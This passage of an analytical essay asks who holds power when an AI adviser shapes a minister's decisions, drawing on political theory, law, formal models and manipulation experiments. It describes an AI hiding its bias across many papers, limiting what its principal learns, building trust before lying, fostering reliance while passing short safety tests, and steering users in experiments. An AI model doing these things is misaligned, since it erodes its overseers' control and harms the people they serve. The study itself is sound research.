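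This suggests an override test, which asks whether she could overrule or dismiss the adviser in practice, with consequences she would be willing to accept. According to Chin and colleagues, control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, along with enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. By that standard, a minister would fail the test if she never noticed a reason to intervene, or if she noticed at once but had no other system that could pay the hospitals' suppliers on Monday.

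A replacement test checks whether the adviser's influence would survive a change of minister. Royal favourites often lost their influence when the monarch died, because it rested on one person's affection. The Duke of Buckingham, the favourite of James I, was an exception and kept his influence when Charles I came to the throne in 1625. Similarly, an election may end the adviser's influence if it depends on this minister's trust, but her successor will inherit it if it depends on software contracts and the habits of the staff.

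The three tests can disagree. Suppose the minister's adviser is only an app on her phone, with the self-serving preferences in the table. By the counterfactual test, its aims prevail, but by the override test she is in control, because she could delete it tonight without disrupting any hospital. The result of the replacement test depends on which apps her likely successors use. The influence will end with her term if they use different ones, but it will continue if they all use the same app she does, even though any of them could delete it too.

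The pattern is reversed for a faithful adviser that runs purchasing in every hospital. The minister's aims prevail in the 60 decisions that depend on them, but she couldn't dismiss the adviser, and it would remain after she left. The app is doing more damage now, but that would end if its user became suspicious for even one evening. The adviser does no damage until an update changes what it promotes, and by then it may be too late to remove it.

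Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) explains what is wrong with such a situation even before the update. Pettit holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master might never interfere but could do so at will. He counts manipulation as interference, including covertly shaping people's beliefs. A leader whom AIs keep in office only because it is convenient for them would be in the slave's position, whatever the leader believed.

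It is less clear that a faithful AI adviser dominates the minister, because a kindly master could choose to turn cruel, whereas a trained system may be unable to do anything except what its training has disposed it to do. The manufacturer, who can change the system with an update, may then be the party most like Pettit's master. Critics have also complained that, under Pettit's definition, domination exists almost everywhere, since enough people acting together could always interfere with anyone. Every ministry is vulnerable to somebody, including its electricity supplier, but the adviser is worse because it also writes the papers from which the minister would learn that something was wrong.

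### When her own wishes explain the outcome

The counterfactual test can fail when the adviser has changed what the minister wants. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes argued that the supreme form of power may be to make people want what you want them to want, so that no disagreement arises. Earlier theorists had looked at who wins open disagreements and who keeps awkward subjects off the agenda.

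Suppose after three years of reading the adviser's papers, the minister sincerely believes that an automated ministry is good in itself. The adviser no longer has to tilt its rankings, because she would pick the automated option from a fair list. If she wanted a ministry staffed by people, 60 decisions would change, so by the counterfactual test she is now in control.

One solution is to apply the test from an earlier date, and ask whether the minister would now hold the opposite belief if the adviser had begun with the opposite aim. If she would, the adviser's aim explains hers, and hers explains the contracts. But her teachers, her party and her newspaper also shaped what she wants, and nobody thinks this gives her old economics teacher control of the ministry. Lukes avoided this problem by counting influence as power only if it goes against the interests of the people it affects. This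 requires a way to identify the minister's real interests, if they aren't what she now wants, and critics have long considered this the weakest part of his theory. In the 2005 edition, Lukes accepted that his original definition was too narrow, and that power over people can also serve their interests.

A more modest standard is whether the minister would keep her new belief after learning how she acquired it, and whether she could still give it up. Chin and colleagues treat being unable to reset one's goals as a way of losing control, separate from failing to achieve them. On this view, where her aims came from matters less than whether she can still revise them.

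Eugene Yu Ji (2026) raises a similar concern about major life decisions in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, using a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People opt for a different future when they face the choice and take it up as their own. They convert when something overrides their agency and gives them new values, and they drift when they reach a different future through inertia. Ji argues that AI can move people towards conversion or drift while they still seem to be opting, even if they have many options.

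Ji gives the example of a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems and claimed to have negotiated an advance of 100,000 yuan for them. It also told him where to meet an agent who would sign the contract, but nobody came. The guard printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. The chatbot clearly changed what he was working towards, but nothing in the story suggests that his trip to the meeting would serve an aim of the chatbot's. The case is evidence that an AI can shape a person's wishes, but not that an AI gained power.

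Another difficulty arises when the minister and the adviser temporarily want the same thing, as they did in her first year. Brian Barry's 1980 article "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" divides a person's success into luck, the chance of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness, how much trying adds to that chance.

In the ministry with the self-serving adviser, 60 decisions could have gone either way. In the first year all 60 go the way the minister wants, but 55 would have done so even if she had never opened the papers, because the adviser wanted the same thing. Only 5 depend on her efforts. When her aims reverse after the election, just those 5 go her way. Her success falls from 60 to 5, while her decisiveness stays at 5. She had very little power in the first year too, but it would have been hard for her to tell.

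Keith Dowding, in *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991), calls it "systematic luck" when people regularly get what they want because of their position in society, without having to act. A minister who always wants the cheapest option may be lucky in this way, since the treasury, the competition between ministries and the adviser all push towards that option. Chin and colleagues' definition of control excludes some luck of this kind, because it requires a person to achieve goals that are not a foregone conclusion.

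Agreement can also make the counterfactual test fail. Suppose a contract goes through if either the minister or the adviser favours it, and both do. Reversing the aims of either one alone changes nothing, because the other still gets the contract through. Someone who tried only these separate changes would conclude that neither had any influence over the contract. The test should therefore also reverse both together, which would show that the contract depended on the aims they shared.

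Finally, the minister may be content with how things have turned out. Barry would still call her lucky, and Pettit would still say that the adviser dominated her if it could interfere as it liked and she couldn't get rid of it. If an AI only runs someone's diary, it seems fair to say that no harm is done as long as that person gets what they want. But a minister holds her powers on behalf of patients and voters, whose wishes reach the hospitals partly through her own. LaCroix points out that a system can work well for one group of people at the expense of another, so the user's satisfaction isn't enough.

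### The people behind a board

Lawyers have long had to identify the person behind a nominal decision-maker. Under section 251 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, a shadow director is a person whose "directions or instructions" a company's directors are accustomed to following. The Act makes exceptions for professional advice, guidance given under statutory powers, and advice from government ministers acting in that role. Without the exception for professional advice, a solicitor whose advice a company's directors always followed might count as a shadow director.

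The leading case on the definition of a shadow director is *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell and another*, which the Court of Appeal decided in January 2000 and the official law reports published in 2001. According to Vistra's *The Deverell case*, the trial judge had adopted a narrow test, under which the board had to do what the shadow director told it and exercise no substantial independent judgement. On appeal, Lord Justice Morritt took a wider view, saying that the law's purpose was to identify people, other than professional advisers, with real influence over a company's affairs. A court doesn't have to find that the directors gave up their discretion or followed instructions mechanically. How either side understood or labelled the arrangement isn't decisive. In most cases it is enough to prove what the person communicated and what happened as a result. Advice can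 count as direction if it isn't professional advice.

The rule is about companies, so suppose that the minister chaired the board of a hospital company and a human consultant wrote her papers. Under the trial judge's test, the consultant could have pointed to the times the minister asked for a fourth option or picked the second-ranked one. Under Morritt's test, neither those occasions nor the minister's sincere belief that she decided everything would help much. Walker Morris' *Directors' duties* points out that a shadow director doesn't have to be hidden, so it wouldn't matter that the consultant worked openly. However, to be a shadow director, the consultant would need influence over more than the chair. In *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others* (2004), the judge required that all the directors, or at least a consistent majority of them, be accustomed to following the alleged shadow director.

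This test would treat a faithful consultant and a self-serving one alike. If the board followed 95 of 100 recommendations from either one, that consultant could be a shadow director, even if the faithful consultant recommended exactly what the board wanted every time. The rule concerns who gives direction, not whose aims that direction serves. That makes sense for a law meant to decide who should have a director's responsibilities, but a finding of shadow directorship wouldn't show that the consultant's aims had prevailed.

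If the consultant is an AI, the shadow director rule doesn't apply, so the exception for professional advice is irrelevant. A shadow director must be a person. A company can be one because it is a legal person, but an AI can't because it isn't, according to *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 lecture on Australian law by Andrew Bell, the chief justice of New South Wales. The position in England is probably the same, since English law doesn't recognise AI as a legal person either and, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, there is no proposal before Parliament to change that.

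Bell also asks why an AI with real influence over a company shouldn't have to meet the standards that apply to directors, and whether its provider, the company using it or both would be liable. He leaves both questions open. The provider could arguably be the shadow director even if it didn't understand what it was doing, since Morritt's test doesn't require proof of that. But the provider would have to have given the directions itself, and a firm that sold the same software to a thousand boards would deny directing any of them.

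Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* applies the equivalent Indian rule, which explicitly covers advice. The column argues that liability would fall on whoever configured the AI, deployed it or was accustomed to defer to it. Under this approach some human is always responsible, but the one who was accustomed to defer is the director who signed. Lawmakers designed these rules to reach the person behind the nominal decision-maker. When an AI is behind the decision, the rule can instead lead back to the nominal decision-maker.

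In a much-discussed case from 2014, a Hong Kong venture capital firm said it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL as a director. Bell notes that VITAL was legally only an observer and had no vote. But according to Bar and Bench, the managing partner said the firm wouldn't invest without VITAL's approval. That amounts to a veto, which counting votes would have missed. The partners had set up the arrangement themselves and could presumably have dropped it, so they knew who was in charge.

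Directors also remain responsible for how they use advice. Bell discusses *ASIC v Bekier*, the first Australian judgment to consider directors' use of AI. The judge said that directors may generally rely on what managers tell them without checking it, unless they have become suspicious or a prudent director would have. A director who follows an AI's advice has less protection. Australian law presumes that relying on advice is reasonable only if the advice came from a person and the director assessed it independently. Bell thinks it extremely doubtful that a director who simply adopted a bot's recommendation could use the usual defence for honest business judgements.

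These duties encourage directors to check the advice they receive, which should catch an adviser who gives wrong figures or cannot defend their reasoning when questioned. They would be less effective against the minister's adviser, because its bias is visible only across many papers, and even a prudent reader reads them one at a time.

### Crimes through an innocent person

Criminal lawyers use the term *innocent agent* for someone who carries out another person's crime without knowing it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, although she was the one who gave the child the apple. According to *Innocent agency*, by Australia's Attorney-General's Department, the prosecution must show that the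 defendant procured the other person's conduct as the defendant's agent.

Legal scholars have applied this rule to AI in both directions. In a model by Gabriel Hallevy, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018), the AI is the innocent agent and its programmer or user is the perpetrator, which fits ordinary misuse. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers the reverse, in which an AI gives people small tasks that look harmless but add up to a crime.

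In one of its scenarios, a user tells an AI agent to make lots of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to establish the company and organise its meetings. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, and the people the agent hired are guilty only if they knew what was going on. The agent planned everything, but the law doesn't recognise it as having a mind, so it can't have criminal intent. That leaves nobody to convict as the planner, the role Saunders played in the poisoned apple case.

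Like Saunders's wife, the minister carries out the act without knowing what it is for. Unlike the wife, she told the adviser what to do, so prosecutors would probably start with her. If she had suspected something and avoided asking, a court might treat her wilful ignorance as knowledge. But her case probably involves no crime. Buying software and outsourcing a staffing forecast are legal, so the doctrine of innocent agency would not apply even if the adviser were human. An AI could therefore gain power through thousands of lawful signatures without giving rise to a criminal case.

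*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes closing part of the gap by holding users and the people an AI hires strictly liable, whatever their intentions, for risks that are common knowledge. It proposes similar liability for developers over systemic risks and harm to the public. These rules would give victims someone to sue and operators a reason to be careful. They wouldn't help operators notice a hidden aim, and they would punish some operators for being deceived.

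*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, observes that many of the legal problems with AI arise partly because AI has no legal personality. It raises the option of granting AI systems some form of personality, which it calls potentially radical and doesn't recommend. The Bar and Bench column objects that the European Parliament's 2017 proposal for electronic personhood failed because it risked shielding the people responsible. The objection would be especially strong in cases of misuse, where an operator could ask for something harmful and let the AI take the blame.

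### Three questions instead of one

Since the tests disagree so often, it may be better to ask who can decide, whose aims prevail and who is answerable than to ask who has power in the ministry. The minister can decide, at least on paper, and is answerable for all 100 decisions. The adviser's aims prevail in 55 of the 60 that could have gone either way.

Morriss argues that people want to know about power for different purposes: to find out what others could do to them, to hold someone responsible, or to judge how well a society treats its members. The question of whose power it is may therefore have more than one answer. A hospital manager who needs an exception to a rule has to find someone who can grant it. A public inquiry needs to know who should answer for what happened. Someone worried about AI takeover mainly wants to know whose aims are shaping the outcome and whether anyone could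 still change that.

The remedies also differ. A second supplier that could take over the hospitals' purchasing within a week would make the minister more able to decide, even if she never used it. Rerunning old papers with different aims could show whose aims prevail, but wouldn't give her an alternative supplier. Making her personally liable for mistakes might persuade her to read more than one page, but she would still have forty papers a day.

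Someone who agrees with Nagel could object that only the question about aims is about power, and that the other two are about procedure and blame. That is a reasonable way to use the word. But it is much easier to establish who can decide and who is answerable, because signatures and job titles are evidence of both. As long as the law doesn't treat an AI as a person, whoever is answerable will always be a human or an organisation. Investigators who stopped there would find a minister who had signed everything and accepted responsibility, and would have no reason to look at the adviser.

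## Formal models of advisers and the people who rely on them

A minister may have good reason to sign whatever her adviser recommends. Economists have worked out when a busy superior should approve proposals she hasn't checked, and how far a listener should discount biased advice. Their models were about human advisers, but much of the reasoning also applies to an AI, and a model from August 2026 deals with AI advisers directly.

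### Approving what one has not checked

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish "formal authority" (formal control) from "real authority" (effective control). In their model, a principal and an agent must choose among projects that look identical until someone investigates. At least one project is so bad that neither would pick blindly. The principal learns which project is which with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each can raise their own probability by working harder.

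If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because his recommendation is a better bet than doing nothing or guessing. How good a bet depends on the congruence α, which in the simplest version is the chance that they have the same favourite. If her favourite is worth B to her and his is otherwise worth nothing, her expected gain before the cost of her effort is

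EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose the minister informs herself about 20 per cent of decisions, the adviser is informed about 90 per cent, and they prefer the same option 70 per cent of the time. She then makes 20 per cent of the decisions herself, the adviser effectively makes 72 per cent, and the other 8 per cent lapse. She gets her preferred option about 70 per cent of the time. If they agreed only 30 per cent of the time, she would get it about 42 per cent of the time, but the adviser would still effectively make 72 per cent of the decisions. If their levels of effort stay the same, real authority depends on who has the information, regardless of that person's loyalty.

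A principal who knows that congruence is low will check more. Suppose each further check takes steadily more effort, at a rate that would make checking everything just worthwhile if the minister had no adviser. She should then inform herself about 19 per cent of decisions if α is 0.9, and about 73 per cent if α is 0.3. If she believed α was 0.9 when it was really 0.3, she would get her favourite option 41 per cent of the time instead of 80. The minister makes this mistake, but Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't allow for it because their principal knows α.

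The principal in this model also has a reason to check less, because an agent who expects her to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. This matters less for software, which presumably reads the files whether or not anyone will overrule it. The minister would therefore lose less by checking an AI closely than by checking an ambitious civil servant.

The agent, however, may prefer the principal to stay ignorant. He gains from her being better informed only if the chance that her favourite option suits him exceeds his own chance of being informed. With the figures above, an adviser who agreed with the minister 70 per cent of the time would still rather she didn't investigate, because his own chance of being informed is 90 per cent. If he held the formal authority, he would always want her to be well informed, since he could use what she learned and she couldn't overrule him.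 The minister's right to decide can thus give a self-serving adviser a reason to limit what she learns, for example by keeping the summary to one page.

A principal who hasn't investigated can still use her veto to protect herself from disasters if the agent can prove which of the serious options would do her real harm. She can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled that option out. This wouldn't help the minister much, because every option her adviser puts at the top of the list is defensible.

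### Advice from someone with a known bias

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an adviser can convey to a listener who knows the adviser's bias. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the adviser can say anything without penalty and the listener can't verify it. In the standard example, which Wolitzky (2024) works through in the lecture *Cheap Talk*, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants her action to match the truth, while the adviser wants it to exceed the truth by a fixed amount b. Each of them loses the square of the distance between her action and the action they want.

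Suppose the number is the share of hospital purchasing that it would be best to automate, and the adviser always wants the minister to automate 5 percentage points more. If she believed exact figures, the adviser would add 5 points to the true one. She would expect this and subtract 5, so the adviser would add 10, and so on. She therefore could not believe any exact figure.

An adviser's vague reports can be believable because exaggerating would mean reporting the next category, which would overshoot what the adviser wants. With a bias of 5 points, the most informative set of reports has three categories.

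| Best share to automate | Adviser's report | Share the minister automates |
|---|---|---|
| **0 to 13 per cent** | "Low" | 7 per cent |
| **13 to 47 per cent** | "Medium" | 30 per cent |
| **47 to 100 per cent** | "High" | 73 per cent |

If the best share is 40 per cent, the adviser wants 45. Reporting "medium" leads to a share of 30 and reporting "high" leads to 73, so the honest report, "medium", gets the adviser closer to 45. Each category is 20 points wider than the one below it, which is four times the 5-point bias. A larger bias leaves room for fewer categories, and once it reaches 25 points the adviser can't convey anything.

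The minister in this example automates 50 per cent on average, as she would if she always knew the truth. The adviser's bias makes her decisions less accurate, with a typical error of about 13 points, compared with 29 without advice, but it doesn't push them towards automation overall. Someone who knows an adviser's bias and allows for it can't be steered for three years as the minister was. The reader of the five selected facts in the earlier example went wrong because she forgot that someone had selected them, which a listener in this model never does.

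However, the same minister would do better to let the adviser decide. Its choices would always be 5 points too high, which is a smaller error than 13. A rational person who knew about the bias might therefore hand over control on purpose. She would then be knowingly serving the adviser's aim to a small extent.

A second adviser can help too. Wolitzky describes arrangements in which two advisers who both know the truth report separately, and the listener responds to any disagreement with an action that both would hate, so neither gains by lying alone. Wolitzky concedes in the lecture that such an action may not exist in realistic cases. The arrangement also fails if the advisers can agree on a false report, which would be a particular worry if they were two copies of the same AI.

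### Trust earned on small matters

The minister's main difficulty is that she doesn't know what kind of adviser she has. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) studies a listener who is unsure of an adviser's motives and can judge them only by the adviser's record. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, and can sometimes benefit from exploiting that reputation. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) describes how a bad adviser in this game, whose interests are opposed to the listener's, sometimes tells the truth to build trust and sometimes lies to take advantage of it.

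Suppose the minister starts out 80 per cent sure that her adviser is loyal, and a disloyal adviser would lie about one small matter in ten. After twenty honest answers on small matters, she should be 97 per cent sure. But if a disloyal adviser would never lie about small matters, she should still be 80 per cent sure when the first large matter arrives, however many honest answers she has had by then.

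How long a disloyal adviser waits before lying depends on how much it could gain by lying later. Suppose a lie about a small matter is worth 1 to the adviser and would end its influence, but the adviser knows that in twenty rounds it could tell a lie worth 30. Even if it values each round 5 per cent less than the one before, it should keep telling the truth until then, because the later lie is worth about 11 to it today. Starting with small matters and gradually raising the stakes is a common way to test a new colleague. This catches impatient cheats but works much less well against patient ones.

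In Bénabou and Laroque's later version of the game, honest advisers can also make mistakes, so a lie need not end the relationship. If the minister is 97 per cent sure that her adviser is loyal, and a disloyal adviser is five times as likely as a loyal one to give a wrong answer, one wrong answer should lower her confidence only to 87 per cent. An AI that everyone expects to make occasional mistakes could therefore get away with more than one lie.

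Morris adds that a loyal adviser may lie too. If disloyal advisers always recommend automation, then recommending it makes any adviser look worse, even when the advice turns out to be right. A loyal adviser who wants the minister to listen next time may therefore advise against automating a task that should be automated. If advisers care enough about their reputations, they convey no useful information. Suspicion does make disloyal advisers behave better and helps expose them, but a ministry that treated every recommendation to automate as a warning sign could get worse advice from a loyal AI.

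These models explain how a sensible person can be wrong about whom she is serving. The listener's trust is right on average, so four in five ministers who are 80 per cent sure of their advisers have loyal ones. The fifth has a disloyal adviser, though she saw the same papers and the same good record as the others and made no error of reasoning.

### Reliance as something the adviser can build

Sobel's adviser gains influence by being useful. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) instead models reliance that grows because the messages are engaging or flattering, regardless of the advice's value. The paper responds to the idea that an AI that can only talk is safe because people are free to ignore it. People can ignore any single answer, but over a long relationship they may gradually stop ignoring the AI's answers.

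At any time t, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway, so ε corresponds to reliance. It changes from one round to the next according to the equation

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ).

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor (1 − ε) is the share of decisions that the person still makes independently, so reliance grows more slowly as it rises. If reliance is 30 per cent, η is 0.01 and nothing fades, reliance rises to 30.7 per cent in the next round. If 2 per cent of it fades each round, it rises only to 30.1 per cent, and it can never exceed a third if η stays the same.

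Oberman defines the person's power, for each goal they might have, as what they can guarantee themselves even if the adviser sends the worst possible messages. This definition quantifies Pettit's idea of domination, since it counts what the adviser could do even if it never does it. The adviser's power is the most it could change the person's actions and their results, over the long run, compared with what would have happened without the adviser. Like Nagel's causal account, this second definition compares outcomes, but it varies the adviser's messages rather than its preferences.

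For example, suppose that each day a person chooses between a hard, valuable task and an easy, worthless one, and would always choose the hard one if left alone. At a reliance of 0.47, they can guarantee only 53 per cent of the value, because the adviser could direct them to the easy task the other 47 per cent of the time. If the adviser always told them to do the hard task, they would lose nothing in practice, but they could still guarantee only 53 per cent, since they couldn't resist if its advice changed.

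Oberman proves that relying more on an adviser never increases what a person can guarantee, whatever their goal, as long as the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone. This is because an adviser with more influence can always imitate one with less by sometimes recommending what the person was about to do. An adviser without that ability can be worse off when the person listens more, for example if it wants them to do the hard task but can only recommend the easy one. A chatbot that can write any text should meet the condition.

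### When building reliance pays

The adviser in the model is rewarded only for approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer or send a slightly less helpful message that builds reliance. The second option lowers immediate approval by c. But Oberman assumes that people who already defer to an adviser question its answers less and rate them higher, so approval rises by α for each unit of reliance.

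In the paper's example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade. The first reliance-building message thus costs 0.1 now and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the discount factor γ, which is the weight the adviser gives to the next round's approval relative to this round's. The later gains are worth 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ) altogether, or 0.09 if γ is 0.90 and 0.19 if it is 0.95. They equal the cost when γ is about 0.909. The general formula for this threshold of patience is

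γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

An adviser below the threshold always gives the most helpful answer. With a discount factor of 0.95, approval 14 rounds away counts for about half as much as approval now, and the adviser does best by building reliance from the start and then stopping. Each further message adds less than the one before, because fewer independent decisions remain. When reliance reaches about 0.47, the next message would add 0.53 × 0.19, or about 0.1, which only just makes up for what the adviser loses by sending it. Reliance reaches this level after 64 rounds. The adviser gives plain answers from then on, but reliance stays the same because it doesn't fade.

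| Discount factor | Reliance at which the adviser stops building | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| **0.90** | It never starts | None |
| **0.95** | 0.47 | 64 |
| **0.99** | 0.90 | 229 |
| **0.999** | 0.99 | 459 |

The incentive can disappear if reliance fades. If reliance fell by 5 per cent each round, the threshold would rise to 0.952, so an adviser with a discount factor of 0.95 would only ever answer.

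Oberman interprets the discount factor as a feature of the deployment, reflecting how long the system remembers a person and how long the relationship lasts. The same AI with the same rewards could therefore behave well in short sessions and build reliance in long ones. A safety test using only short sessions would reveal only the good behaviour, even if the AI had not detected the test.

### What a cap and a reset can do

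Checking before launch that no single message can change a person's behaviour much can miss their growing reliance on an adviser. Oberman shows that a check which compares each message's effect with the person's current reliance always passes, because a message can act only through the share of decisions that already follow the advice. The messages can still raise that share from 0 to 0.47, even while recommending exactly what the person was going to do. If the minister's adviser praised her judgement in a paper that endorsed her own choice, the check would find no change in her decision, even if the praise made her rely on the adviser more.

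A cap on influence does better, if the adviser can't persuade people to bypass it. For example, the ministry might require officials to decide 40 cases in every 100 before they see the adviser's paper, so reliance could never exceed 60 per cent. This limits how much of the minister's remaining power the adviser can take away, but the adviser still has an incentive to build reliance up to the cap. The limit can also be loose, because one diverted decision may spoil many later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 5 per cent cap, Oberman's bound allows a person to lose up to half of all the value they could have had.

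Resetting reliance to zero after every session weakens the adviser's incentive to build it, because a reliance-building message can then increase approval only for the rest of that session. At a discount factor of 0.95, the first such message in a 15-round session brings in 0.097 of later approval, just under the 0.1 the adviser loses by sending it. In a 16-round session it brings in 0.102. The adviser's best policy is therefore to build no reliance in sessions of up to 15 rounds and to build some in sessions of 16.

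The right length depends heavily on the adviser's discount factor and on how fast each message builds reliance. For an adviser with a discount factor of 0.99, the limit would be 11 rounds. If each message built reliance five times as fast, the limit would be 3 rounds even at a discount factor of 0.95. A reset also doesn't limit how much influence an adviser can gain within a session if the adviser has some other reason to seek influence. At a growth rate of 0.2, reliance could rise from 0 to 96 per cent in 15 rounds.

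It is also unclear what would perform the reset. The paper describes it as a memory wipe, but much of a person's reliance lies in their own habits. If the ministry wiped the adviser's memory every evening, the minister would still be used to signing the top option the next morning. Any reliance that lasted overnight would keep rewarding the adviser on later days, so the incentive could last too. A break from the adviser long enough for the minister to get used to deciding again would be closer to what the model assumes.

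Neither safeguard reverses what has already happened. Suppose the ministry owns its hospitals and can never buy them back once it sells them. An adviser whose influence is capped at 5 per cent recommends a sale in every round, and each time the minister has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing. After 100 rounds, the chance that the ministry still owns the hospitals is 0.6 per cent. Resetting her reliance between sessions doesn't prevent an eventual sale either, as long as the adviser can regain a little influence in each session. Oberman's measure of a person's total loss therefore counts the value already steered away separately from the power they have lost over what remains. An irreversible decision needs its own safeguard, such as a second signature from someone who hasn't read the adviser's papers.

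### How much depends on the assumptions

The person in Oberman's model either obeys a message or does what they would have done without it. Real people can also use what they learn from advice to choose something else. A driver whose navigation app suggests a detour might guess that there is traffic ahead and take a third route, and the minister sometimes asks for a fourth option. Oberman shows that people who use advice in this way can guarantee themselves at least as much as the model predicts, so the model may overstate their loss. It isn't known whether their power falls steadily as reliance grows, though at full reliance they are no better off than anyone else.

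The listener in Sobel and Crawford's model is at the opposite extreme. She never simply obeys, and she draws the right conclusion from every message. Most people are probably somewhere in between. They also tend to rely less on an adviser whose advice turns out badly. Oberman deliberately leaves this out to study the worst case, so an adviser that built reliance with flattery and poor answers might lose it sooner than the equation predicts.

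Other omissions make the model too optimistic. The model holds the person's goals fixed, so it can't describe a minister who has come to value automation for its own sake. It also holds fixed their skill at deciding alone, although people who stop practising usually get worse. A cap or a reset could leave the minister free to run purchasing without the adviser when she no longer remembers how.

The model's most useful result for the minister's case is that the adviser can gain power without planning to. An AI rewarded for approval over a long enough period would build reliance whatever its operator wanted from it, and that counts as an aim in the sense used here. Oberman cites experiments in which models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate people. But the result depends on the assumption that reliant users give higher ratings. Without it, the threshold rises to 1 and building reliance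 never benefits the adviser. The example's figures are also illustrative, not estimates from a real system, and a chatbot trained with rewards for one answer at a time might have no reason to account for rewards 64 rounds ahead.

Seeking reliance is also different from using it for a further purpose. Both of the adviser's working messages recommend the easy task because Oberman set up the example that way, and approval gives the adviser no reason of its own to prefer that task. An approval-seeking AI might get people to rely on it heavily and then give them good advice. The danger would be that someone else, or a later version of the system, could use that reliance for another purpose.

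Finally, the equation does not include what the person believes. Someone could follow an adviser 47 per cent of the time and know it. If the minister knew, she could set her own cap by writing down her choice before opening the paper.

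## Experiments on whether people notice being steered

The minister would take precautions against her adviser only if she suspected something. Researchers have put people in roughly her position by giving them an AI assistant that seems helpful but has a hidden goal. People often follow the assistant towards the option it is promoting, and few report noticing. In nearly all of these experiments, however, the researchers supplied the goal, so those experiments test how easily an AI can steer people, not whether any AI has an aim of its own.

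### Advice from an assistant with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants, all running on GPT-4o. Each person faced three imaginary decisions, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, an over-budget one with needless features, and a cheap one that required a costly subscription. People rated the options before and after discussing them with the assistant for at least ten turns.

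The neutral assistant was told to help the user. The manipulative assistant had a secret target, one of the harmful options. It was told it would earn 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third assistant had the same target and scoring, plus a list of psychological tactics such as guilt trips and false urgency. All three had the results of the user's personality test.

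With the manipulative assistant, people switched to a harmful purchase in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent with the neutral one. For the emotional problems, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. An assistant given only the secret target had almost the same effect as one also given the list of tactics.

People made a fair number of bad switches even with the neutral assistant. If neutral and manipulative assistants were equally common, someone who saw a user switch to a harmful purchase could be only 68 per cent sure that the assistant was manipulative. Each group had only about 40 people, and the products were imaginary and unbranded. People spending their own money might be less willing to change their first choice.

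Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* has a much larger sample, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two health supplements. About a third of them read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to promote one side. In half of those conversations, Gemini also had instructions to use manipulative methods, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, it had instructions not to deceive the person or invent information, so this version is the closest to the minister's adviser.

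The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched to the side the cards or the AI favoured.

| | One-sided cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | 31 per cent | 46 per cent | 49 per cent |
| **Investment funds** | 35 per cent | 62 per cent | 65 per cent |
| **Health supplements** | 46 per cent | 41 per cent | 55 per cent |

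On policy and investments, the AI that was supposed to be honest did nearly as well as the manipulative one. The cards were biased too, so its lead over the cards came from talking to people rather than giving them text to read. It had no lead on health supplements. The cards there looked like reviews from other users, which may have made them more convincing. The researchers also suspect that the model's safety training made it follow its instructions closely and repeat itself.

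People's behaviour changed less than their beliefs. After talking to the AI that was told not to deceive, 60 per cent staked a small bonus on their investment plan, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the cards. When the topic was public policy, the AI had no reliable effect on donations to a related campaign. Results in India often differed from those in the other two countries, so a ministry couldn't assume that the findings applied to its own staff.

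The AI tended to change more minds in conversations where it maligned some other group or cast doubt on people's other sources of information, and fewer in those where it appealed to fear or guilt. These are only correlations, but the first pattern resembles the story about the politician whose AI undermined a trusted human adviser.

### Who noticed

Two studies from 2023 found that AI can influence people without their noticing. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice changed people's judgements in whichever direction it argued, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without it. Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions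 favoured one side. The suggestions affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards, and many didn't notice the slant. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found that people defer to an AI's moral advice, though not blindly.

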